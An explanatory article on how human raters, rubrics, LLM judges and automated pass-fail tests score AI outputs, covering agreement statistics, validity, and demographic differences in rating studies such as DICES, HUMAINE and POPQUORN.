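# Rater demographics, rating instructions and pass-fail scoring in AI evaluation

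## What human raters and automated tests do in AI evaluation

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a task, and a person or a program scores the output. Developers use the scores to choose between versions of a model, and people outside the company use them to decide how much to trust the model.

People score some AI outputs by judging, for example, whether a summary is accurate, whether a reply is rude, or which of two answers they prefer. Programs can score others by running code or comparing an answer with a key. A human score depends partly on who gives it, while a program applies the same check no matter who runs it. That consistency is much of the appeal of automated tests, although someone still has to decide what they should check.

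An item is what receives a score, such as a single response or a whole conversation. A rater is a person who scores, labels or compares items. Many papers use "annotator" or "labeler" instead of "rater".

### One response, scored five ways

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a Python function that finds the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or usually the average of the two middle values when the list has even length. The chatbot replies with a short function that sorts the list and returns the element at the middle position, followed by a clear and friendly explanation. The function works on lists of odd length, but for 3, 5, 8, 10 it returns 8 instead of 6.5.

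A rater using a 1–5 scale might give this code a 4, while another who happens to try an even-length list might give it a 2. The score alone doesn't show whether the rater noticed the bug. Scales can also be longer and rate separate aspects of quality. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed data in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

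In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses side by side and picks the better one. Raters don't need to agree on what a score of 4 means, but a win doesn't show whether either response was good.

A rubric is a list of criteria that the rater checks one by one. For example, the criteria might be whether the function returns the right value for an odd list, whether it does so for an even list, and whether the explanation matches the code. A rater with this list will probably catch the bug, because the second criterion covers it. Whoever wrote the rubric has done part of the judging in advance and has decided that friendliness won't count.

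An LLM judge is a language model that takes the place of a human rater and can return a rating, a preference or a filled-in rubric. It is used mostly because it is cheaper than human grading. RAND, the American research institute, describes evaluation of open-ended tasks as a choice between naive automatic metrics and expensive human grading, and tested five ways of setting up a language model as the grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, warns that the verdicts can vary from run to run and that the judge needs calibration against human graders.

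The last option is an automatic check. A unit test is a small program that tests another program. Here it calls the function with 3, 5, 8, 10 and returns "fail" because the function returns 8 when the correct answer is 6.5. Nobody reads the explanation that came with the code. If the user had asked for the number instead of code, an exact-match check would compare the reply with the string "6.5", and a strict one would reject "13/2". For AI agents, which act through software tools, the check often inspects the end state. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but as Anthropic points out, the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. All of these checks are forms of pass-fail scoring, in which a fixed procedure returns pass or fail for each attempt. The program that returns the result is called the grader.

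### Measuring agreement

One rater gave the median function a 4 and another gave it a 2. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, and the natural way to repeat a human score is to ask someone else. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) treat this as arguably the strongest kind of reliability one can feasibly test, since it requires different people working independently from the same instructions to produce the same data within a tolerable margin.

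The simplest statistic is the percentage of items on which two raters agree. It is easy to misread, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha allows for that:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) gives a small example in which two raters, Meg and Owen, each label ten items 0 or 1. In AI evaluation, a 1 could mean "this response is harmful". A table shows how many items received each pair of labels.

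| | Owen gives 0 | Owen gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg gives 0 | 5 items | 3 items |
| Meg gives 1 | 1 item | 1 item |

The two raters agree on six of the ten items, so the observed disagreement is 0.40. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all twenty (fourteen 0s and six 1s) differ, which is 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is then 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.442, or about 0.095, so the raters' 60 per cent agreement is barely better than chance.

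An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means that the labels have no relation to the items, and a negative value means that the raters disagree more than they would by chance. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compared 46 models with a human standard and applied the customary cut-offs, which treat alpha as reliable from 0.80, tentative from 0.67 to 0.79, and unreliable below that. These cut-offs are conventions, and a team that can easily reverse a wrong decision can accept a lower alpha.

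For a 1–5 rating, alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement, so that 4 against 5 counts less than 1 against 5. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people judged the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 when the points were treated as ordered and 0.48 when they were treated as unrelated categories.

Rare labels cause the most confusion, because raw agreement can be high while alpha is low. Suppose two raters screen 100 responses for harmful content and each flags five, with no overlap. They agree on 90 responses, but alpha is about −0.05. Real data can show a milder version of this pattern. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four studies with fewer than 14% positive labels, where raw agreement was above 85% and alpha was below 0.45. When labels are this rare and there are only 100 texts, changing one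 label can also move alpha a lot, so a low value is itself weak evidence.

Many AI papers instead report Cohen's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each score. Hayes and Krippendorff object that this allows systematic disagreement between two raters to raise the value. Kappa also has the same problem with lopsided scores. In the news-summary data, pairs of raters gave exactly the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, yet a weighted kappa was only 0.50. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute this to how often most raters gave a 7.

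### Why agreement does not prove validity

Suppose that ten raters all give the median function a 4 because they liked the explanation, and none of them ran the code. They agree perfectly, but they have all missed the bug. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues more generally that several indicators may agree because they share a bias or a convention, and that their agreement counts towards validity only if there is a substantive account of why they measure the intended property.

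Validity is how far a score supports the claim drawn from it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains in a primer on measurement theory that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. The primer follows a standard account in which the argument is a chain of inferences: from the performance to a score, from the score to similar tasks, from those tasks to the real domain, and finally to a decision. Any of these inferences can fail. The failed unit test is excellent evidence that this function mishandles even lists, but poor evidence that the model can't program.

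In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) measured the gap between reliability and validity. Im ran AI agents through 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer, then scored every conversation in several ways, including an automatic check that compared the final database with the known correct state and an LLM judge that read the transcript. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored a conversation twice, but it agreed with the automatic check on 56.2% of conversations.

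That comparison alone can't show which of the two was wrong, so Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. On whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly, the automatic check matched the human labels in an estimated 82% of conversations and the judge in 58%. The main judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so the 58% doesn't indicate how well the best judges perform now. Both methods disagreed with the human labels in many conversations even though the judge was almost perfectly consistent and the automatic check would return the same verdict on every rerun.

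### The output, the rater and the question

A human score can vary with the output, the rater or the question. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly sorts disagreement among raters into data, annotator and task factors.

Evaluations are meant to measure differences between outputs, but some of those differences are due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt well on one attempt and badly on the next. An output can also be ambiguous. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, where a rater can't tell whether the text is hate speech without knowing who wrote it.

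A rater effect is a systematic influence on a score that comes from the rater rather than the output. The simplest is severity, a tendency to give lower scores than other raters give to the same outputs. Some raters also favor the middle of the scale, and some differences between raters correlate with age, politics or country. An unusual rater is not necessarily a bad one. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) distinguish statistical bias, meaning distance from the average label, from prejudice. A rater who belongs to the community that a text is about may give labels far from the average because she knows more than the other raters.

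The question includes everything raters read before they score, its wording and layout, and any gaps in the instructions. For example, if guidelines for labeling names don't cover a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", each rater has to choose whether Berlin is a place or an organization.

A small change to an evaluation can change which model wins, as in this invented example. Models A and B each write a median function. B's function has a bug but comes with a friendly explanation, while A's is correct and has no explanation. Ana and Ben each score both answers from 1 to 5 for code quality. Ana is severe and Ben is lenient, but both score A one point higher than B.

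| What changes | Scores for A | Scores for B | Average A | Average B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ana 3, Ben 5 | Ana 2, Ben 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | A |
| Output: A tries again and forgets to sort the list | Ana 1, Ben 3 | Ana 2, Ben 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | B |
| Rater: Ana scores only A, Ben only B | Ana 3 | Ben 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 | B |
| Rater: Chloe, who cares most about explanations, replaces Ben | Ana 3, Chloe 2 | Ana 2, Chloe 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | B |
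| Question: "How useful is this to a beginner?" | Ana 2, Ben 4 | Ana 3, Ben 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | B |

When Ana scored both models, her severity lowered both averages equally, so it didn't affect the comparison. It determined which model won only after she and Ben split the work. Chloe, however, ranks the answers in a different order, and having her score everything won't cancel that out.

Generalizability theory is a statistical framework for dividing the variation in scores among its sources. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models as raters, and separates real differences between responses from shifts in severity and from effects that reorder the responses. When all raters score all the responses, a team that only wants a ranking can ignore the severity shifts, but they matter to a team that will release a model once it averages 4.0, because they change the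 average.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write the separation as an equation:

log-odds of a score over the next one down = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − that rater's threshold between the two scores

In the news-summary data, T5 had the highest raw average score of the AI systems. After adjustment for the raters' severity and their use of the scale, two systems trained on human feedback scored above both T5 and the summaries written by people. The analysis fitted each system separately because a version with all the systems together could not be estimated. The adjusted scores may therefore not share one scale, so I would not rely on the new ranking.

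### Three meanings of "objective"

People often call automatic checks objective, and they can mean three things by it.

Some questions have a right answer regardless of what a rater thinks. For example, the median of 3, 5, 8 and 10 is 6.5 under the usual definition. Such questions are less common than one might expect. Fleisig and colleagues cite disagreement in image classification over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". They argue that on some tasks, reasonable people who fully understand the instructions will still disagree, so there is no single true label.

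People who call an evaluation "objective" may mean that its scoring is mechanical, so the same output always gets the same verdict, or that the task has a right answer. Mechanical scoring doesn't require a right answer. A program can fail every essay under 500 words, for example, though that rule doesn't measure how good the essays are. A person can also judge a task that has a right answer, as when a mathematician finds a hole in a proof. The two senses are easy to confuse. Anthropic lists "objective" among the strengths of code-based graders and elsewhere uses the word for tasks with correct answers.

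Or they may mean that the result supports the claim, which is validity again. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) gives the example of a mathematics benchmark, where a high score might indicate skill at test problems or a broader ability to reason, even though the questions have right answers and are scored mechanically. A failing score can also mislead. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the evaluation as written, although it had found a better solution for the user.

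The unit test for the median function is objective in the first two senses. Whether it is objective in the third depends largely on which lists the test's author included. If the test had used only lists of odd length, the buggy function would have passed every time, no matter who ran it.

Pass-fail scoring by automated tests removes human raters and the wording of their instructions from the verdict, but chance still affects the output. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time. People still choose the tasks and write the tests, and a mistake in a grader can recur every time it runs. For anyone who runs or relies on an evaluation, the practical question is which rater problems pass-fail scoring removes, which it leaves in place, and which it creates.

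## Measuring how ratings differ between demographic groups

To find out whether two groups of raters judge AI outputs differently, an evaluator has to show both groups the same outputs. If younger raters score one set of chatbot replies and older raters score another, a gap between their averages could come from the raters or the replies, and collecting more ratings the same way won't show which. In a crossed design, every rater scores every item. This is expensive, so many evaluators use a weaker version in which some raters from each group score each item.

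### Uniform shifts and interactions

Suppose two groups score the same answers from models A and B on a 1–5 scale. Group 1 gives A an average of 4.0 and B an average of 3.5, while group 2 gives them 3.5 and 3.0. Like Ana in the earlier example, group 2 is equally harsh on both models, and this uniform shift leaves A's lead unchanged at 0.5.

Now suppose group 2 gives A 3.0 and B 3.5 instead. The overall averages are still 3.75 and 3.25, but the groups now prefer different models. This is a group-by-model interaction, meaning the gap between the groups depends on which model they are rating.

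| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Pool with 70% from group 1 | Pool with 30% from group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift: model A | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.85 | 3.65 |
| Uniform shift: model B | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.35 | 3.15 |
| Interaction: model A | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Interaction: model B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A wins in both pools under the uniform shift, but under the interaction A wins in one pool and B in the other. A finding that group 2 scores half a point lower is consistent with both cases, so a team can't use it to tell whether its ranking depends on who did the rating.

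The size of the interaction is A's lead in group 1 minus A's lead in group 2. This is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the uniform shift and 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 for the interaction. A smaller interaction can leave the order unchanged. If group 2 had given A 3.5 and B 3.4, A would still lead in both groups, but by only 0.1 in group 2.

Interactions are also harder to measure than overall leads. With two groups of equal size, the margin of error on the difference between their leads is twice the margin on the average lead. Measuring the interaction with the same precision therefore takes about four times as many raters.

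### A false gap from unbalanced assignment

As when Ana and Ben split the work, a uniform shift can corrupt a ranking if the groups don't contribute equally to each model's ratings. Take two equally good models, each of which gets 4.0 from group 1 and 3.5 from group 2. If group 1 supplies 80% of the first model's ratings and 20% of the second's, the averages are:

first model: 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 3.9

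second model: 0.2 × 4.0 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3.6

The 0.3 gap comes entirely from how raters were assigned to the models. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would only make it look more certain. The gap disappears within each group, because group 1 gave both models 4.0 and group 2 gave both 3.5. Such an imbalance can arise unintentionally when a team collects ratings for a new model months after the old one and a different mix of people is online.

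### DICES: the same conversations for every rater

In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues applied the crossed design to chatbot safety. They had 123 raters in the US each judge the chatbot's last reply in the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke it into an unsafe reply. Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation. For each conversation, raters answered 16 questions on topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made the verdict "unsafe". The team later excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as going suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters gave 36,400 verdicts, about a third of them "unsafe". The chatbot is long out of date, so the data are useful mainly as evidence about raters.

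*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation from this set in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. About 70% of the Black raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. A majority vote of the full pool labels the reply unsafe, but a majority vote of only the White raters would not.

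Those percentages are 16 of 23 people and 9 of 25 people. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 7 to 60 percentage points, and the typical gap is probably smaller than this one because Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration. The crossed design rules out unequal assignment as an explanation for the gap. Although DICES contains 350 verdicts from each rater, any comparison of its Black and White raters rests on only 48 people.

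For their main analysis, Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with a second DICES set, which raters in the US and India had labeled. The combined data included 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 verdicts. They fitted a multilevel model, a regression that gives each rater and each conversation its own baseline, and then added the raters' characteristics.

Neither race nor gender showed a clear effect alone, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were substantially more likely than White raters not to rate a conversation "safe", and East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate one unsafe. White and South Asian women reported more risks than men of the same race, while East Asian women reported fewer. These opposite effects partly cancel out when an analyst compares all women with all men.

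The gap between groups also depended on the conversation. For raters who identified as Indigenous, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" verdict rose from 20% on conversations experts considered benign to 53% on those they considered extreme. For White raters, it rose by only 11 percentage points. Averaging over all conversations would understate this interaction between group and item.

These results need more caution than the number of verdicts suggests:

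- Only ten raters identified as Indigenous. Those with a high-school education or less were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes no difference at all.
- Allowing for combinations of characteristics barely improved the model's fit. It explained about 60% of the variation in verdicts either way.
- The model had no term for country, although many of the raters lived in India. Some of the effect for South Asian women may therefore be a difference between India and the US.
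- The paper reports a strong effect of age but contradicts itself on the direction. One passage has older raters giving fewer "safe" verdicts, and another has younger raters giving more "unsafe" ones. Anyone who needs the answer should rerun the analysis on the public data.

Safety experts also labeled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of the ordinary raters on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. If the experts had differed only in being uniformly stricter, every disagreement would have been of the first kind, apart from chance. Most were, so the experts seem to have been mostly just stricter. That kind of difference would greatly change how many replies a company thinks it has to fix.

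### HUMAINE: do groups rank models differently?

DICES covers a single chatbot, so it can't show whether groups would choose different models. Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants, built HUMAINE to answer that question. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports comparisons of 28 models by 23,404 people in the US and UK. Prolific recruited them to fill 22 groups, each defined by country and one of age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant picked a topic and typed messages that went to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant chose the better model or declared a tie.

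Pairwise comparison removes uniform shifts. A participant who dislikes chatbots will dislike both of them, and the vote shows only which one she dislikes less. This is visible in the statistical model behind the ranking, which in simplified form is:

advantage of A over B = (strength of A − strength of B) + (group adjustment for A − group adjustment for B)

The adjustments depend on the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. If a group liked every model less by the same amount, its adjustments for models A and B would be equal and would cancel. Any group effect that remains in the rankings is therefore an interaction between group and model, meaning that the group's adjustments differ from one model to another.

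A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The clearest example of a difference by age is Mistral's Magistral Medium, which ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18–34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and did better with older participants. These models are now old, so the evidence that rankings vary with age matters more than the rankings themselves.

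Some of this movement is noise. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, and nearly tied models will swap places when new people vote. If chance alone ordered eight models, a model's rank would differ between two independent samples by about 2.6 places on average. The 2.8 places therefore can't all reflect disagreement between age groups. An analyst could estimate the noise by repeatedly shuffling the age labels among participants and recalculating the ranks. Only movement beyond what the shuffled data produce is evidence of an age effect.

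Still, noise affects all three characteristics, so it doesn't readily explain why ranks moved about twice as far by age as by ethnicity. Magistral's fall is also less likely to be due to chance because it appears in both countries.

A harder problem is that the age groups didn't judge the same outputs. Both models in a comparison received the same messages, so each vote was fair to them, but the participants chose the topics. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about sports, for example, younger people would seem to prefer a model that is good at sports even if everyone had the same taste. This may not matter to a company choosing a chatbot for older customers, since those customers will also choose their own topics. But it matters for any claim that older people want something different from the same conversation.

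The ranking model also treats the effects of age, ethnicity and politics as separate and adds them together, so it can't represent the kind of combined effect that Homan and colleagues found. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using the share of ties. Combinations of characteristics explained between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates between groups, depending on the country and the pair of characteristics. However, some of the British groups were very small, with only 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK.

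Prolific has a commercial interest in concluding that evaluators need large, diverse samples of people, but it has released the data, and others have begun to use them. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, analyzed HUMAINE and votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers to their own prompts. They looked for a mixture of models that would serve the worst-served group as well as possible, and tested it on the 20% of votes they had held back. The mixture improved that group's results on both datasets, with HUMAINE's participants grouped by ethnicity. If the group differences had been pure noise, they would not have carried over to new votes. This is only moderate evidence that the differences are real, because spreading the choice over several models also makes results more stable in general.

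In the LMArena data, Khalaf and colleagues grouped voters by the language of their prompts and calculated how often two randomly drawn groups preferred opposite models. For the five most divided of many pairs of models, the figure was 42–47%, typically because voters who wrote in English preferred one model and those who wrote in Chinese, Polish or Russian preferred the other. Groups count as opposed even if 51% of one and 49% of the other prefer the same model. The answers also differ by language, so a model that writes poor Polish will lose on Polish prompts no matter who votes.

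### When raters supply the answer key

Raters can affect a model's score without seeing its output, because many automatic evaluations use human labels as the answer key. Ding, You and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling* for programs that judge whether a speaker in a video is being positive or negative. They had 886 US crowdworkers provide new labels for 500 short clips, then scored three existing programs against labels from different mixtures of raters.

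One program, MulT, was 77.8% accurate when scored against the mix of rater ages and genders that best matched the clips' original labels, and 72.9% accurate with the mix that matched them worst. Its predictions were the same in both cases, so the difference of 4.9 percentage points came from whose labels counted as correct. Ding and colleagues used an optimizer to find these two mixes, so the difference is closer to an upper limit than a typical effect. When they weighted the raters to resemble the US population, every program's accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of its value with the best-matching mix.

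Their results by gender contain both a general shift and an apparent interaction:

| Program | Accuracy against women's labels | Accuracy against other raters' labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MulT | 76.8% | 73.2% | −3.6 |
| MAG-BERT | 74.6% | 74.2% | −0.4 |
| MAG-XLNet | 75.4% | 72.6% | −2.8 |

All three programs score lower against the labels of raters who aren't women, but MulT's score falls much more than MAG-BERT's, which puts MAG-BERT ahead. MAG-BERT's lead in the second column is only five clips out of 500, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

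Even the general drop could come from noisier labels rather than differences in perception. Women supplied 73% of the new labels, so the averages for everyone else are based on fewer ratings per clip and are noisier. That noise would lower every program's accuracy even if all the raters saw the clips the same way. An evaluator can check for this by drawing equal numbers of ratings per clip from each group before comparing them.

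Ding and colleagues also found that the two newer programs lost their lead. MAG-XLNet beat MulT by 86.1% to 79.1% on the original labels, but MulT was ahead on the labels weighted to match the US population. The researchers connect this reversal with the raters' demographics. However, MulT was also ahead with the mixture of new raters that best matched the original labels, so the relabeling probably explains more of the reversal than the demographic mixture. The new raters also had different instructions, because the team didn't have the training videos that the original raters had watched.

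### Beyond the US and UK

Much less evidence comes from other countries. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched more than a thousand records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. They sorted the raters into cultural zones, such as Latin American or Confucian, using a map based on the World Values Survey.

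In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict ratings even after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The effect was modest. Adding zone to the analysis reduced the unexplained variation between raters by an average of 4.6% across the eight datasets, and most of the variation was between people from the same zone. It takes a separate test to check whether a group difference remains once a model allows for individual raters.

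A small average effect can still change the labels of particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the raters into four broader cultural groups and looked for items that a majority of exactly one group would probably call unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of most datasets, and an evaluation that left out that group would have labeled them safe. One was a comment that the Roman Catholic Church should "wise up". All five raters from one group considered it harmful, but none of the eight from another did. With so few raters per group, many such splits will be due to chance. Under a stricter threshold for certainty, the share of such items fell to about 3%.

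Of the DICES conversations rated in the US and India, 107 were judged unsafe only by the group from countries with more traditional values and a stronger emphasis on security. Another 23 were judged unsafe only by the group from more secular countries that put more weight on self-expression. As with the safety experts, most of the difference seems to come from one group, here the first, rating more severely. But a uniform difference in severity can't explain the 23 unless they are noise.

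Studies that compare models across countries have so far found a mixture of agreement and small reversals. *PLURAL* (2026) tested a model designed to reflect values from around the world against an unmodified baseline, without telling participants which was which. The new model came out ahead in all three countries, with an estimated chance of being preferred of 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. Only the Brazilian result was not significantly above 50%, but this doesn't establish that Brazilians differ from the others, which would take a direct test of the gap between countries. The researchers had also planned to include Malaysia and Zimbabwe but couldn't find enough participants there on Prolific.

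*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared models on marketing ideas, found that rankings differed by country. Australian and British respondents tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while Americans preferred OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries. But the models were so close that the order matters little. The gap in strength between the best and worst was usually below 0.3, and on the standard scale for such comparisons, a gap of 0.3 means the best model would beat the worst about 57% of the time. Unlike HUMAINE, the study found no significant reordering by age, so HUMAINE's age effect may not extend to other tasks.

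Country averages can also hide a lot of disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in five countries and scored each person on whether their chosen responses leaned towards traditional or secular values, and towards security or self-expression. Scores varied widely within every country. A team that recruits a few raters from each of many countries may therefore learn more about those raters than about their countries.

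## Telling a group difference from the habits of individual raters

A few raters can misrepresent their country, or any other group being compared. Most participants in a study give many ratings, and someone who scores harshly does so every time, so a handful of harsh raters can make their whole group look harsh.

In an invented example, two groups of five people rate the same 100 chatbot replies from 1 to 5. Nine of the ten people give an average score of 4.0. The tenth, who belongs to group 2, gives an average of 2.0 and pulls that group's average down to 3.6. If each person's ratings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 1, a test that treats all 1,000 ratings as independent puts the gap of 0.4 at 5.5 times its standard error. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a ratio above about 2 conventionally counts as statistically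 significant.)

Yet only one rater differs from the rest. When a test compares the five raters' averages in one group with the five in the other, the standard error is 0.4. The difference between the groups is just one standard error, so the evidence for a group difference is negligible. The crossed design doesn't help, because each group still has only five raters.

### The design effect

Medical researchers have the same problem when they sample patients from a few clinics, because patients of one clinic tend to resemble each other. Their standard correction also works for ratings:

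design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of ratings per rater. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between raters, after setting aside differences between items. The design effect is the factor by which the variance of an estimate grows, so the standard error grows by the square root of that factor. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* shows that with an ICC of only 0.01, ten observations per cluster raise the standard error by about 4%, while 1,000 make it 3.3 times as large.

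Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would carry the same information. Every rating counts in full if the ICC is 0, while a second rating from the same person adds nothing if it is 1. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* gives the equivalent example for patients, noting that measuring a second patient has no advantage when all the patients in a practice are identical.

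This form of the correction applies to characteristics that stay the same across all of a person's ratings, such as age or ethnicity. It doesn't apply when every rater scores both of the models being compared, because each rater's severity then cancels out.

### POPQUORN with and without a term for raters

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of ratings and other annotations from a sample of people who matched the US population in sex, age and race. For one task, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 13,036 ratings of 1,500 comments in total. Black raters scored the same comments 0.18 points higher than Asian raters, the reference group. The reported gap was 4.12 times its standard error (z = 4.12), which would almost never occur by chance.

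The regression behind this result gave each comment its own baseline but not each rater, so it treated one person's 50 ratings as if they came from 50 people. As an illustration, assume an ICC of 0.2:

design effect = 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8

The standard error is then about 3.3 times as large, and z falls from 4.12 to about 1.3, which could easily happen by chance. The 13,036 ratings provide about as much information on this question as 1,200 independent ones. Even if each rater had given 5,000 ratings instead of 50, the total would have been equivalent to only about 1,300 independent ratings.

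The assumed ICC of 0.2 is not extreme. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) describes a benchmark in which three people rated the emojis that language models chose for 290 sentences. Differences between the three raters accounted for 22.1% of the total variation in scores, and differences between the models accounted for 0.7%. Dropping a single rater could change which model came first.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) directly tested whether the group differences in POPQUORN reflect the habits of individual raters. They refitted the original regression twice, once with a baseline for each comment only and once with a baseline for each rater as well. The table shows four of the group differences.

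| Comparison | Gap in points, comment baselines only | Standard error | Gap in points, rater baselines added | Standard error | p-value with rater baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian raters | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic and Asian raters | −0.41 | 0.08 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Non-binary raters and men | −0.23 | 0.06 | −0.23 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Ages 25–29 and over 65 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.30 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

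All four differences were highly significant in the first version. In the second, no demographic difference in the regression was significant at the usual 0.05 level, although several age differences came close.

The gaps barely changed. Individual baselines don't absorb a real group difference, because the regression still estimates the gap from the average baseline in each group. But it now compares that gap with how much people within a group differ from each other.

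The standard error for Black raters grew by a factor of 3.6, slightly more than in the illustration. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* gives a formula for calculating the ICC from the design effect, and the result here is about 0.24.

Pei and Jurgens concluded that Black participants found the comments significantly more offensive than every other racial group. The data neither support nor refute that conclusion. The 95% interval for the gap between Black and Asian raters now runs from about −0.13 to 0.50 points, and half a point would be a large difference on a five-point scale. The interval is wide because the comparison includes only about 30 Black and 20 Asian raters.

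### Which differences remained in four datasets

The refit was a side check in a much larger analysis. Maurer and colleagues modeled four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful language, with baselines for both raters and texts. They tested rater characteristics, text properties such as the number of hateful words, and interactions, for a total of 455 possible effects in POPQUORN alone. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability under the model, excluded zero.

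No characteristic of the raters survived on its own in POPQUORN or in the Measuring Hate Speech data, where the analysis covered 1,385 raters. Most of the effects that did survive were properties of the texts, such as the number of words with negative sentiment. But some interactions survived too:

- In POPQUORN, hateful words made little difference to the ratings of younger people but raised the ratings of older people. Men and women also differed in how they rated comments that named particular people, such as Trump.
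- In the Measuring Hate Speech data, age mattered in opposite directions depending on politics. Among conservatives, older people gave lower hate ratings than younger people, and among liberals they gave higher ones. These patterns could cancel out in an analysis of age alone.
- Hindu raters in the same data appeared to respond differently to texts with slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues traced this to chance in who rated what. More Hindu raters happened to receive such texts, and they tended to rate those texts as not hateful.

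The interaction between age and hateful words needs more caution than the one between age and politics. The model included a personal baseline for each rater but not a personal sensitivity to hateful words, because estimating that sensitivity would have taken too much computation. If raters differ in this sensitivity, a few especially sensitive older raters could produce the interaction, just as one severe rater produced the gap in the invented example. The personal baselines do guard against this error for the interaction between age and politics, because both are traits of the rater.

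A third dataset, D3CODE, has 4,309 raters from several countries. Maurer and colleagues split them at random into two halves and analyzed each separately. The only rater characteristic that had an effect on its own in both halves was a score for how much a person values protecting others from harm. About 40% of the effects that appeared in both halves were interactions between a rater's characteristics and certain kinds of words. One of these suggests that women rate slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men do.

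Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both sets of raters, even though the two sets had similar demographics and rated the same texts. For example, an interaction between living in Egypt and abusive words appeared in only one set. A team that had recruited only those raters would probably have reported it as a finding about Egyptians.

The analysis of the fourth dataset, a collection of toxicity ratings of social media comments, used three random subsets with different raters and comments. Two rater characteristics were still associated with the ratings in all three subsets: whether the person was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both questions are so close to asking whether the comment is toxic that the answers explain little about which people find which comments toxic.

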